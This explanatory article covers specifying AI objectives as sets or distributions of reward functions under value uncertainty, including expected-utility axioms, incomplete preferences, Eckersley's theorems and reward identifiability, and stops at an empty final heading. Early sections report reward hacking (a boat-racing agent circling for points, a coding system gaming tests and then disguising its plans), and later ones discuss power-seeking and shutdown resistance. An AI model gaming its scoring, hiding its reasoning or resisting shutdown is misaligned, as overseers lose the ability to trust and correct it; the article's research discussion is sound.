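# Specifying AI objectives as families of acceptable values under value uncertainty

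## What it means to give an AI system one objective or a family of them

In artificial intelligence, an objective is a function that scores outcomes or behaviour, with a higher score meaning that the system has done better. Designers usually give a system one function, which they write down or infer from what people do. They can also use several functions together, as a family of objectives, when they do not know which one is right, when they doubt that any single one is, or when more than one would be acceptable. The subject draws on machine learning, decision theory and the part of moral philosophy that deals with uncertainty about values.

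### Objectives, policies and returns

Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. The system passes through a series of situations, or states. It takes an action in each one and receives a number, the reward. The objective here is the reward function, which fixes the reward for every state and action. A policy is a rule that determines what the system does in each state. Because chance affects what follows from an action, the same policy can earn different totals on different runs. Its return is the expected total, an average in which each possible course of events counts in proportion to its probability. Zhou and Li (2024), in *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual formula, which in slightly simpler notation reads:

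U(π, r) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ·r(s₁, a₁) + γ²·r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

Here π is the policy, r the reward function, s and a the state and action at each step, and E the average over courses of events. The factor γ is at most 1, and a smaller γ makes later rewards count for less.

In decision theory, an objective is represented by a utility function, which scores outcomes. The expected utility of an option is the average of its possible outcomes' scores, weighted by probability. If an operation has an 80% chance of adding ten years of life and otherwise adds none, its expected gain is eight years. The 1995 paper *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* treats the utility function as external to the agent. The function defines the problem that the designer wants solved, and only some agent designs contain an explicit copy of it.

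Suppose a hospital buys a program to book its operating theatres. The program's policy determines which patient comes next, based on the waiting list and the free slots. The hospital's board is considering three objectives: the years of life added, the number of patients treated, and the priority given to the worst off. Engineers offer four policies, plans A to D, and score each from 0 to 100 on every objective.

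| Plan | Years of life gained | Patients treated | Priority to the worst off |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 90 | 0 |
| B | 52 | 52 | 50 |
| C | 60 | 45 | 60 |
| D | 10 | 20 | 100 |

No plan is at least as good as another on all three scores, so the scores alone don't rank any pair of plans. Plan A scores highest on years and patients but lowest on priority. Plan D scores highest on priority but lowest on the other two. Plan C beats Plan B on years and priority, but B treats more patients. A board that wants a ranking therefore has to add something, such as weights or a rule for choosing.

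### The intended objective and the proxy

All three columns might also be wrong. The intended objective is the one the designers would endorse if they could state it correctly, supposing there is one. The proxy is the objective they write down or the system learns, and it may differ from the intended one. If the hospital rewards its scheduler for each completed operation, the scheduler can raise its score by filling the week with short, minor procedures while the long heart operations wait.

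Real systems have done comparable things. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) describes an agent trained to maximise its score in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The agent went in circles, scoring highly but never finishing the race. The *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue et al., 2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference, describes a later case in which an AI system exploited flaws in how its programming work was scored to pass tests without solving the problems. When the developer trained it to avoid planning such exploits, it learned to disguise its plans.

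Gabriel warns that the policy that maximises an almost correct proxy could still be disastrous by the true objective. A strong optimiser searches for whatever scores highest on the proxy, and some of the highest scores may occur where the proxy and the true objective differ.

One response is to stop relying on a single function. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, argued that agents built on reinforcement learning will often work at cross-purposes to people, because they aim to maximise expected reward, which does not match human goals. He proposed "value learners" instead. *Value learning*, a page on the forum LessWrong, quotes his central idea that the agent receives "a pool of possible utility functions" and a probability for each, which depends on the agent's interactions so far. The agent weights each function by its probability and maximises the result. Designers then have to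 specify what counts as evidence about the right function, instead of specifying the function itself. Later authors worked on this and found problems. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, observed that an agent which updates its values is also selecting its future values. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the agent treats reward as evidence about the true utility function rather than as the thing to maximise. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) shows that when an agent can influence what it will learn, maximising the expected reward of the function it finally learns can make it do worse, with certainty, by every function in the pool. Parallel work on learning human preferences from behaviour includes inverse reinforcement learning (inferring a reward function from what people do) and assistance games, in which a system helps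 a person whose goals it has to infer.

### Four reasons for using a family

Dewey's pool represents ignorance about which single objective is right. Watching people reduces this ignorance but may not end it. *PAGAR* (2023), a paper on inverse reinforcement learning, notes that several reward functions can fit the same expert demonstrations even when the demonstrations are unlimited. In an extreme case, a reward function that gives the same reward whatever happens makes every policy optimal, so it fits any behaviour.

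Ignorance of this kind does not always prevent a decision. Destercke (2026), in *Uncertainty in preference modelling*, assumes a single user whose preferences follow one true model, a weighted average of two criteria. The first criterion initially has six possible weights, from 0.1 to 0.9. The user is fairly sure that the weight is above 0.5 and thinks that it is not far from 0.5. Taken at face value, these statements leave 0.6 and 0.75. An option that scores 0.8 and 0.5 on the two criteria is then worth 0.68 or 0.725, and one that scores 0.5 and 0.8 is worth 0.62 or 0.575. The first option wins under both weights, so the user can choose it without knowing which weight is right. The user still cannot tell whether it wins by more than 0.1, because the margin is 0.06 under the first weight and 0.15 under the second.

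There may be no right weight to find, though. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that utility functions face practical and conceptual difficulties when several independent objectives matter and cannot be reduced to one another. In the hospital, this would mean that no fact settles how many added years of life make up for passing over the worst-off patient. The board's preferences would then be incomplete, since it might rank neither A nor D above the other and still not regard them as equally good. Eckersley argues that if a network trained on human feedback ends up producing a utility function or a complete ranking, the problem persists through every stage of training, because the human supervisors' choices show the same tension.

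Different people may also hold different values. A surgeon, a finance director and a patients' representative could each have a complete and settled ranking of the four plans, yet disagree with one another. More information about the hospital might not resolve the conflict. Song and colleagues call disagreement over how AI systems should behave fundamentally unsolvable, but note that many institutions accept voting as a way to manage it. Gabriel says theorists' central task is to find fair principles that people with differing moral beliefs could endorse on reflection, rather than to identify the true ones. He adds that data alone cannot settle the matter, because someone has to decide whose behaviour the system should learn from. Keeping a family of objectives at least records the disagreement before anyone decides how to combine the views.

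The remaining reason is that sometimes any of several objectives would do. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) suggest that a designer may think of a task as a set of acceptable policies rather than as one best policy. Zhou and Li build on this idea and count a reward function as aligned with a task if every acceptable policy earns a higher return under it than every unacceptable one. The example task in *PAGAR* is to reach a target state with a probability above 90%. Many reward functions could separate the policies that pass from those that fail. These functions could still differ on which passing policy is best, but that is harmless for this task.

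How often real problems allow several acceptable objectives depends on the standard the designers set. Gabriel distinguishes a minimalist conception of alignment, which ties a system to some plausible scheme of human value and avoids unsafe outcomes, from a maximalist one, which seeks the correct or best scheme. Several objectives can easily meet the minimalist standard. He suspects that we may ultimately need more than that, since a system could be safe and reliable and still fall far short of what is best.

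### Candidate sets and acceptable sets

A family of objectives is a candidate set if one member is right but nobody knows which, and an acceptable set if any member would do. The same three functions could form either, and the table of plans would be identical, but the test for a policy would differ. A policy should do well on every member of a candidate set, since any of them may be the right one, but it only needs to do well on one member of an acceptable set.

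A close parallel in programming is the distinction between "don't know" and "don't care" choices. *Don't Know / Don't Care nondeterminism*, an undated page on logic programming, gives the example of a teacher who tells a class that one of them must clean the board and does not mind who. An operating system that saves a file can likewise use any of several blocks on the disk. When a program searches for a solution, by contrast, the branch that leads to one is unknown, and a wrong choice matters. Once the operating system has begun writing to one block, it should stay with that block. A system with several acceptable objectives should similarly commit to one, since a scheduler that prioritizes years of life in the morning and the worst off in the afternoon may do well on neither.

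Confusing the two kinds of set leads to bad inferences. Suppose that exactly one of the board's three objectives is right, and an engineer concludes that plan A is good enough because it scores 100 on years of life gained, which belongs to the family. This reasoning would be sound for an acceptable set. It fails for a candidate set because years of life gained may not be the right objective, and plan A scores 0 if the right one is priority to the worst off.

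A reviewer can also make the opposite mistake. If the board would be content with any of the three objectives, a reviewer who rejects plan A for its zero is applying a requirement the board didn't set. But calling a set acceptable is a strong claim, because it means the designers could live with the result of following the best policy for any one member alone. If the board regards all three considerations as respectable but would still refuse plan A on seeing the zero, the three objectives were never an acceptable set.

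Statisticians face a related hazard, because two kinds of set share the same mathematical model but call for different formulas when a statistician gets new information. Couso and Dubois (2014), in *Statistical reasoning with set-valued information*, call them "epistemic" and "ontic" sets. An epistemic set represents incomplete knowledge of one true value, such as a range of dates that contains a president's birthday. A candidate set is epistemic, and it should shrink as evidence comes in. The elements of an ontic set together make up one real thing, such as the languages that a person speaks. An ontic set is not an acceptable set, since nobody may pick one language and drop the rest. It is closer to the case where no single ranking is right and the three scores jointly describe what the hospital cares about. That case, and the case of people with different values, fit neither of the two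 definitions neatly. In both cases a policy may still have to account for every member, but the reason is the plurality of values or fairness to the people who hold them rather than ignorance.

Both kinds of set can appear in one problem. The reward functions that Zhou and Li count as aligned form an acceptable set, because the best policy under any one of them is acceptable. If the designers could identify one aligned function, they would only need to optimise that function. Usually they cannot, because the learner does not know the task. Zhou and Li therefore collect the reward functions under which the expert's demonstrations score well, and train one policy to score well under all of them. They assume that this collection contains aligned functions. They advise against expanding it to include every possible reward function, because finding a policy that performs well under all of those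 is impractical.

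## Arguments for a single objective and against it

A candidate set presupposes that one of its members is right. Decision theory supports this with the argument that anyone whose preferences meet a few conditions ranks options as some single utility function would, whether or not they can write that function down. Much of the dispute over single objectives concerns one of these conditions.

### The expected-utility axioms

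The classic result is a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern about preferences between lotteries. A lottery is an option that leads to various outcomes with known probabilities. The theorem rests on four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
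- Independence: if X is at least as good as Y, then a gamble between X and some third lottery is at least as good as the same gamble with Y in place of X.
- Continuity: if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good as Y.

A person's preferences satisfy all four if and only if some utility function represents them, meaning that one lottery is at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high. The function is unique except for its zero point and unit, like a temperature scale.

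Independence was once the most doubted axiom. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) defend it with an example. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana chooses between two coins with the same chance of landing heads. Tails wins chocolate with either coin, but heads wins the apple with one and the banana with the other. Since the coins differ only in the fruit, the person should choose the apple coin, whatever the chance of heads.

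If the hospital board's preferences satisfy the axioms, the theorem shows that an intended objective exists, and the board is right to look for it. But the theorem doesn't identify which function it is, so the engineers may still need a candidate set while they find out.

### When preferences fit one reward function

Reinforcement learning needs a reward for each step, which is more specific than a utility function. The reward hypothesis, proposed by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, is that maximising the expected sum of these rewards captures everything we mean by goals and purposes. Bowling and colleagues set out to find the exact conditions under which the hypothesis holds.

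The four axioms already yield a kind of reward. At each step, the designer can reward the system by the amount that step changes the utility of everything that has happened so far. But this reward may depend on the entire history, which a system with limited memory cannot track. Most of the field instead uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest observation and action.

To get a Markov reward, the paper adds a fifth axiom. Suppose a person compares two possible futures and then puts the same extra step in front of both. The axiom requires the strength of the preference between them to change by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, that depends on the extra step and not on the futures behind it. If γ is 1, the strength stays the same. Preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there is a utility function u that obeys:

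u(step, then future) = r(step) + γ(step)·u(future)

Here r is the Markov reward function. Applying the equation repeatedly gives a policy's return as a discounted sum of rewards, with a discount that may vary from step to step. The result also applies when a designer holds the preferences and passes rewards to a separate learning system, although the rewards may then depend on things that only the designer observes.

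The fifth axiom can fail in ordinary tasks. Suppose a designer will accept any policy that takes different actions in two situations and no policy that takes the same action in both. Abel and colleagues used a case like this to show that Markov rewards cannot express every task, because the reward for an action in one situation cannot depend on the action chosen in the other. Bowling and colleagues trace the failure to their fifth axiom, and later work by Abel and others repaired it by enlarging the state. The fifth axiom therefore limits how a designer can express an objective as rewards, but a designer whose preferences violate it can still have an objective.

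### Completeness and the money pump

Failing completeness is more serious, because no utility function can then represent the preferences. Having to choose between two options doesn't make someone's preferences complete, because the choice may be arbitrary. Thornley, in *There are no coherence theorems*, distinguishes indifference from what he calls a preferential gap, and tests for the difference by improving one option slightly. If the board is indifferent between plans A and B, it should prefer plan A once that plan treats one more patient. If it still prefers neither, it has a preferential gap, and its preferences are incomplete.

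The usual defence of the axioms is the money pump, a series of trades that leaves someone worse off by their own standards even though they knew every offer in advance. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) uses money pumps to argue that rationality requires the axioms, and claims to have compelling arguments for all of them except continuity. Thornley points out that Gustafsson's arguments for the three axioms other than completeness assume that preferences are complete. If the money pump for completeness fails, those arguments rest on an unsupported assumption.

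That pump needs three options. Take plans A and B from the hospital's table, and suppose the board ranks neither above the other. Add A-minus, a version of plan A that treats slightly fewer patients. The board prefers A to A-minus, but the loss is too small to settle the comparison with B, so A-minus and B are unranked as well. The board holds plan A, and a supplier announces two offers:

1. The board may keep A, which ends the matter, or swap it for B.
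2. If the board has swapped, it may keep B or swap it for A-minus.

The board doesn't prefer A to B or B to A-minus, so its preferences allow it to swap A for B and then B for A-minus. If it makes both swaps, it ends up with A-minus when it could have kept A. A board that was indifferent between A and B would prefer B to A-minus, so it would refuse the second swap.

The board can avoid this loss, however, by keeping A at the start or stopping at B, and neither choice goes against its preferences. Thornley therefore proposes a policy of never choosing an option worse than one already turned down. Under this policy, a board that has given up A for B refuses to trade B for A-minus.

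This policy never forces the board to act against its preferences, provided that strict preferences are transitive, the board knows the offers in advance and it can work out what it would do later. Suppose the board has turned down A and now faces two options, Y and Z. The policy rules out Y because Y is worse than A, so there is a conflict only if Z is worse than Y. But then Z is also worse than A, and a board that foresaw these offers would not have turned down A for two worse options.

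Petersen, in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, turns the idea into a general rule. The agent may pick any plan that is acceptable now, unless another plan that is acceptable now beat it at an earlier point. He proves that an agent that uses this rule and reasons backwards from the end of the decision never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when chance affects the outcome. *Let's look for coherence theorems* also precisely states the claim that only utility maximisers avoid dominated strategies, and argues that it is false in general.

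In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell take the opposite view. They argue that an agent with incomplete preferences can commit itself to more complete ones and do strictly better even by its original standards. Thornley replied in the comments that they had considered only one decision rule, under which the agent refuses a trade if any of its utility functions ranks the new option lower. That rule does lead to losses. If the board holds A and can reach an improved A only by first switching to B, it will refuse B because B scores lower on years of life, so it never gets the improvement. Agents that plan ahead don't have to follow that rule.

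The reply works, but it makes the agent's choices depend on its history. If two boards with identical preferences both face a choice between B and A-minus, the one that gave up A has to refuse A-minus, while the other may take it. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* identifies the premise this reply rejects as Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that a choice should depend only on what can still happen. People who find that premise compelling will not accept the reply. An AI system would also need a reliable record of the options it had declined.

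When options appear that the agent did not foresee, its past choices can force it to pick one of two unranked options over the other. Petersen shows that this effect is limited. If the options fall into groups, where each option is ranked against all the others in its group but none outside it, then under certain assumptions the agent can still choose arbitrarily among at least as many options as there are groups.

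Wentworth also objected, in the comments on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, that once the agent has settled on a plan, it behaves as if its preferences were complete. Petersen answered that one choice does not reveal a preference, since an agent that picks B over an improved A today might choose the other way if it faced the same options again. Both points seem right. The agent hasn't acquired a utility function, but an observer who cares only about what it does next may see no difference. This matters for the proposal in *The shutdown problem* to train agents to have incomplete preferences so that they don't resist being switched off.

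### A cycle that no complete ranking can satisfy

The reply to the money pump shows at most that incomplete preferences are permissible. Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* goes further and argues that high-stakes systems should not have a complete ranking. His evidence comes from population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. A system that allocates doctors' time and money may have to make such comparisons, because it trades off lifespan, quality of life and fertility.

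The simplest theorem he presents comes from the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius and combines four conditions that sound reasonable. It is easiest to follow with example numbers, on a scale where any life above zero is worth living.

| World | Population | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| W1 | 1,000 people at 100 | 100,000 | 100 |
| W2 | 1,000 people at 101 and 1,000,000 at 1 | 1,101,000 | about 1.1 |
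| W3 | 1,001,000 people at 2 | 2,002,000 | 2 |
| W4 | 1,001,000 people at 3 | 3,003,000 | 3 |

Under the Dominance Addition Condition, making everyone better off and adding lives worth living does not make a population worse, so W2 is at least as good as W1. Under the Inequality Aversion Condition, if the badly off group is large enough, a population of the same total size in which everyone has the same welfare, at a level between those of the two groups, is at least as good as the unequal population. If a million people is large enough, W3 is at least as good as W2. Under the Egalitarian Dominance Condition, one equal population is better than another of the same size if everyone in it has higher welfare, so W4 is better than W3.

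The Quality Condition requires that some population whose members all have the same very high welfare be at least as good as any population whose members all have very low positive welfare. If W1 is such a high-welfare population, it is at least as good as W4. But the other three conditions together imply that W4 is better than W1. No utility function can satisfy all four conditions, because it would have to give W4 a number that is both higher than W1's and no higher than W1's.

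One reply to the theorem is to give up one of its four conditions. Maximising total welfare satisfies the first three here but violates Quality, since it ranks W4 first. Maximising average welfare satisfies Quality but violates Dominance Addition, because average welfare falls sharply from W1 to W2. Some philosophers accept such results, but Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build one into a system while people remain so uncertain and divided about which condition to drop. The theorem rules out only a ranking that meets all four conditions, so a correct ranking could still exist if one of the conditions is false.

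### How much uncertainty the cycle requires

Eckersley proposes making the objective uncertain instead. One of his two methods uses a partial order, which can leave pairs of outcomes unranked. If the two outcomes that a condition compares are unranked, the condition is not violated outright. He proves that relaxing only one condition in this way is never enough.

The proof is short. Label the worlds in the cycle w₁ to wₙ, where each condition requires the next world to be at least as good as the one before and the last condition requires w₁ to be at least as good as wₙ. Suppose only that last condition is relaxed, so that w₁ and wₙ are unranked. All the others hold, which gives:

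w₁ ≤ w₂ ≤ … ≤ wₙ

By transitivity, w₁ ≤ wₙ, so the two worlds are ranked, which contradicts the supposition. The same argument works wherever the gap is, since the numbering can start at any point in the cycle. At least two conditions must therefore be uncertain.

Relaxing two conditions is also sufficient. In the example, a partial order can leave W1 unranked against the other three worlds and rank those three W2, W3, W4 from worst to best. This relaxes Dominance Addition and Quality, the two conditions that involve W1, and keeps the other two. A system with this order still has to act when W1 is among its options. Eckersley suggests that it could do nothing, ask a person, choose at random or look for a clearly better action, and admits that none of these is ideal.

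His other approach assigns probabilities to complete rankings. This suits someone who thinks that a correct ranking exists but doesn't know which it is. Let pᵢ be the probability that the ranking violates condition i. Every complete ranking violates at least one condition in the cycle, so the expected number of violations is at least one. That expected number is the sum of the separate probabilities:

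p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ ≥ 1

If all of these n probabilities were below 1/n, their sum would be below 1. At least one condition is therefore violated with probability 1/n or more. Eckersley reaches the same bound with a longer argument. If each of the first n − 1 conditions holds with probability z, they all hold together with probability at least 1 − (n − 1)(1 − z), and whenever they all hold, the last one fails. Raising z lowers the probability of violating each of the first n − 1 conditions but raises the minimum probability of violating the last. These two probabilities are equal at z = (n − 1)/n, where each is 1/n.

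A cycle of three shows that the bound is attainable. Take three outcomes A, B and C, unrelated to the hospital's plans, and require A to beat B, B to beat C, and C to beat A. Give each of the following rankings, written from best to worst, a probability of one third:

| Ranking | A beats B | B beats C | C beats A |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | holds | holds | fails |
| BCA | fails | holds | holds |
| CAB | holds | fails | holds |

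Each condition fails in exactly one ranking, so each has a one in three chance of being violated. In the table, A has a two-thirds chance of being better than B, B has the same chance of being better than C, and C has the same chance of being better than A. A system designed always to move to whichever of two outcomes was more likely to be better would therefore cycle through all three endlessly, and anyone could keep taking its money by charging a small fee for each move.

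The bound is modest, at only 10% for a cycle of ten steps. A system certain of one ranking also satisfies it, because that ranking violates at least one condition with probability 1. The mathematics shows how far uncertainty can spread the violations, but whether to spread them is a separate ethical judgment. Eckersley favors spreading them, arguing that a system that samples from well-supported actions would at least not sacrifice the same principle every time.

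### Two conjectures about certainty and power

Eckersley also suspects that certainty about values makes powerful systems dangerous. Many AI safety researchers worry that a system with almost any objective would try to gain power over people, because people might get in its way. Eckersley offers two conjectures but doesn't prove them.

The totalitarian convergence conjecture is that powerful agents whose objectives are certain, open-ended and always favour more of something will try to disable or disempower other agents in all or almost all cases. The pluralistic non-convergence conjecture is that powerful agents with uncertain objectives will not do so unless the other agents probably threaten a wide range of objectives. The support for these conjectures is largely an analogy with politics, where totalitarian movements have often claimed moral certainty.

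The second conjecture looks doubtful as it stands, because it doesn't say how the agent acts on its uncertainty. Once Dewey's value learner has nothing more to learn, it behaves like an agent that is certain of one function, the probability-weighted average of the functions in its pool. If that average is open-ended, the first conjecture predicts that the agent will disempower others, while the second predicts that it won't. The agent could also be uncertain between objectives that all benefit from more resources. Any protection would have to come from the decision rule or the prospect of learning more, as well as from the uncertainty itself.

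### Several objectives that one number may not capture

In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) argue against the single objective from within machine learning. They were responding to David Silver and colleagues, who had argued that maximising a single number is enough to produce every ability associated with intelligence, and that this number can represent weighted combinations of objectives. Vamplew and colleagues want systems to receive a vector instead, with a separate reward for each objective.

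Their main technical point is that weighted sums rule out some reasonable compromises. In the hospital's table, plan B scores 52, 52 and 50. Its lowest score is higher than any other plan's, so a board that wants to avoid doing badly on anything might well choose it. But no set of weights ranks it first. The average of plans A and D is 55, 55 and 50, which is at least as good as B in every column, so either A or D will score higher than B whatever the weights.

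They add that a single number cannot represent some kinds of priority. Under a lexicographic ordering, for instance, a self-driving car would compare routes on safety first and use travel time only to break exact ties. They also argue that separate rewards let a system learn about each objective on its own, so it can adjust quickly when priorities change and explain a bad outcome by showing which trade-off it made. Finally, they doubt that designers can find one correct number, since people disagree about ethics and revise their priorities.

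Bowling and colleagues have the best answer to the technical part. They accept that vectors can express preferences that single numbers can't, but those preferences violate at least one of the axioms. For example, a rule that maximises one quantity subject to a minimum on another can violate independence. Suppose the board wants the most years of life, subject to an expected priority score of at least 40. It prefers B to A, because A scores 0 on priority and so misses the minimum. If each plan is mixed equally with D, the mixture with A scores 50 on priority and 55 on years, and the mixture with B scores 75 and 31. Both mixtures meet the minimum, so the board now prefers the one that contains A, although independence requires that mixing both plans with D leave its preference unchanged.

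Lexicographic orderings violate continuity. A car that put safety strictly first, for example, would accept any delay to remove the smallest risk of a crash, and might never drive. Choosing Plan B doesn't require violating continuity, because a single objective doesn't have to be a weighted sum. The board could score each plan by its lowest value in any column, which would rank B first.

The argument about expressive power therefore depends on whether the designers accept the axioms, but the practical argument does not. Even if a correct single number exists, keeping its components separate lets people see what a system is trading away and adjust the components when the chosen number turns out to be wrong.

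### Values without a common measure

The incommensurability argument is that some values have no common measure, so no exchange rate between them is correct. Bowling and colleagues mention justice and mercy as possible examples. Thornley gives the example of choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone might have no preference between them, and adding a dollar to the egg might not change that. A utility function cannot represent this attitude. If it gave the two options equal scores, the person would prefer the egg with the dollar to the album, and if it gave them unequal scores, the person would already have a preference. Dropping completeness allows such attitudes, and Nau shows in *The shape of incomplete preferences* that a set of expected utilities can then replace a single one.

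The person may have a complete ranking, though, and not know what it is. They may be unsure how much the album means to them, and a dollar is too little to overcome that doubt. They would hesitate with or without such a ranking, so the example alone doesn't show that the values lack a common measure. Someone who believes in a hidden ranking can treat the problem as ignorance and use a candidate set.

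There is also a practical reply, which applies even if no exchange rate is true. Suppose the hospital doesn't rank years of life against priority to the worst off, and two wards make separate decisions. One ward gives up ten years of life to help one more of its worst-off patients. The other gains ten years by helping five fewer. Neither ward makes a mistake by the hospital's standards, because each chooses between unranked options. But together they gain no years and help four fewer of the worst-off patients. Any fixed rate would prevent this, because the first trade makes sense only if helping one such patient is worth at least ten years, and the second only if it is worth at most two.

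The board could avoid the loss by planning both wards together instead of setting a rate. But large organisations delegate decisions because nobody can plan them all at once, so a single rate can be useful even to a board that doubts there is a true rate.

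## How a family of objectives is written down and narrowed by evidence

To program the family of objectives, the hospital's engineers need it in a definite mathematical form, whether or not the hospital believes in a true exchange rate. Each of the usual forms leaves something out.

### Four forms for a family

A plain set lists the objectives or states a condition that picks them out, such as "any weighted average of the three columns in which years of life get at least half the weight". This suits people who can rule out some objectives but have no basis for ranking the rest by likelihood. Lazzati and Metelli use plain sets in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) because they assume only that the true reward function is somewhere in the set. The drawback is that a far-fetched objective counts as much as a plausible one and can dominate a cautious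 system's choices.

A probability distribution adds a credence for each objective, the probability that it is the right one, as in Dewey's pool. Evidence then shifts credence gradually instead of removing objectives. The designers need a starting distribution, or prior, and an objective that starts with zero credence stays at zero whatever the evidence. Averaging over the distribution also requires the objectives' scores to share a common scale. With equal credence in the hospital's three objectives, plan A averages 63 and plan D 43. If the engineers multiply every priority score by ten, the plans still rank the same on priority, but D now averages 343 and wins easily.

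A partial order starts from comparisons between options instead, and leaves some pairs unranked. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, proved that such an order is equivalent to a family of objectives. Suppose someone's preferences between lotteries satisfy the usual expected-utility axioms except completeness. Then there is a set U of utility functions such that, for any lotteries p and q:

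p is at least as good as q exactly when E_p[u] ≥ E_q[u] for every u in U

Here E_p[u] is the expected utility of p according to u. The person ranks two lotteries only when all the utility functions agree. The theorem requires a technical condition that any finite list of possible outcomes meets.

If U is the hospital's three columns, neither plan A nor plan D ranks above plan B, but a fair coin toss between A and D does, because their average score is higher than B's in two columns and equal in the third. Asking the board about gambles therefore reveals preferences that comparing the four plans would miss.

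The theorem also establishes that the set U is unique in a well-defined sense, but different lists of functions can still produce the same order. If the engineers add the average of the three columns as a fourth objective, no comparison changes, because a lottery that is at least as good on all three is at least as good on their average. The engineers therefore cannot tell from a partial order whether the family consists of three distinct objectives or every weighted mixture of them, and a partial order cannot represent credences. *Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory* (Hara, Ok and Riella, 2015) generalises the theorem. It starts from independence alone and adds continuity, completeness and transitivity one at a time, so it also covers people whose preferences are not transitive.

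The fourth form is a neighbourhood around a proxy, meaning every objective close enough to it. For example, it might contain every reward function that never differs from the proxy by more than a fixed amount, or every one that correlates well enough with it. This suits designers who think their proxy is roughly right, but the result depends heavily on how they measure closeness. Multiplying a reward function by ten changes its values a lot but not how it ranks policies, while a change of one hundredth can reverse the ranking of two nearly tied policies. A neighbourhood may also exclude the intended objective if the designers left out something important, such as emergency patients, because the intended objective may then be far from the proxy in that one respect.

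### Turning evidence into constraints

To narrow a plain set, engineers translate each piece of evidence into a condition on the reward function. Lazzati and Metelli list the usual translations. If an expert behaves optimally, the true reward function must give no policy a higher return than the expert's. If someone judges one course of events at least as good as another, the function must give the first at least as high a total reward. Less standard statements also work, such as "this action is worth 80% of that whole course of events". The feasible set contains the reward functions that meet every condition.

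Suppose the hospital's head scheduler has one free slot and can book a heart operation, a hip replacement or a cataract operation. The engineers consider all 27 reward functions that give each operation 0, 1 or 2 points. On Monday all three patients are ready, and she books the heart operation. If she books optimally, the heart operation must be worth at least as much as each of the others, which leaves 14 functions. On Tuesday no heart patient is ready, and she books the hip replacement over the cataract operation, which leaves ten. The table shows four of the 27 functions at each step.

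| Heart | Hip | Cataract | After Monday | After Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | removed | removed |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | remains | removed |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | remains | remains |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | remains | remains |

The last row is a constant reward function, which fits any behaviour, so no further bookings could rule it out. But if the scheduler says that she strictly prefers heart operations to hip replacements and hip replacements to cataract operations, only 2, 1, 0 remains.

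That result depends on the coarse scale. If the engineers allow fractions, the values 2, 1.9, 0 and 2, 0.1, 0 both fit her ranking, but two hip replacements are worth more than one heart operation under the first set and less under the second. To settle this, she would have to compare whole schedules, not just single operations.

The feasible set also depends on how well the engineers think she chooses. If they assume only that her choice is within 1 point of the best, Monday's booking leaves 22 functions instead of 14. The weaker assumption is safer because overestimating her skill can rule out the intended objective.

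### Reward functions that evidence cannot separate

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out for several kinds of evidence which reward functions remain possible even with unlimited data. They did this by finding the changes to a reward function that leave the data the same. The remaining ambiguity is harmless for a given use if all the reward functions that fit the data give the same result in that use.

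One such change is potential shaping. Pick any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and add γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward at every step. Over a whole course of events, with γ below 1, the discounted additions come to:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Every later term appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so only the starting term is left. The policy doesn't affect the starting state, so the expected returns of all policies shift by the same amount and their ranking stays the same. A scheduler could earn points for preparing a patient and lose them, with the right discount, once the operation begins. This would make the rewards at each step very different without changing the best policy.

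Another change moves reward between the possible results of one action. Suppose a surgeon's operation succeeds 80% of the time. One reward function gives 10 for success and 0 for failure, and another gives 5 for success and 20 for failure. Both average 8, so both favour operating over a treatment worth 7 for certain. Someone who sees only the surgeon's decisions can't tell which function she has.

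The difference matters when engineers use the learned function elsewhere. At a second hospital, the operation succeeds only half the time. The first function now gives operating an average reward of 5 and ranks it below the other treatment, while the second gives it 12.5 and ranks it even further above the other treatment than before. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If an action's consequences differ between the two environments, then for any value, some reward function fits the original data and gives the action that expected reward in the new environment. This particular freedom exists only when the reward depends on what happens after the action, not just on the current state and action.

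Comparisons avoid some of this ambiguity, since comparing a successful operation with a failed one would expose the second function immediately. Mistakes can make comparisons more informative. Someone who always picks the better of two courses of events reveals only their order, but in a common model of human error, people make more mistakes when two returns are close. At one setting of that model, a person picks the better option 73% of the time when the returns differ by 1 and 88% of the time when they differ by 2. With enough repetitions, an observer can infer the size of the gap from these frequencies. This works only if the model of error is exactly right, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that real people are unlikely to fit such models perfectly.

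They find that the ambiguity of most sources does no harm when the goal is only to find the best policy in the environment where the data was collected. Error-free comparisons are an exception, because a ranking alone doesn't settle choices between gambles. They also suggest collecting data in several environments, since most sources leave similar ambiguities within a single one.

### Preferences and irrationality

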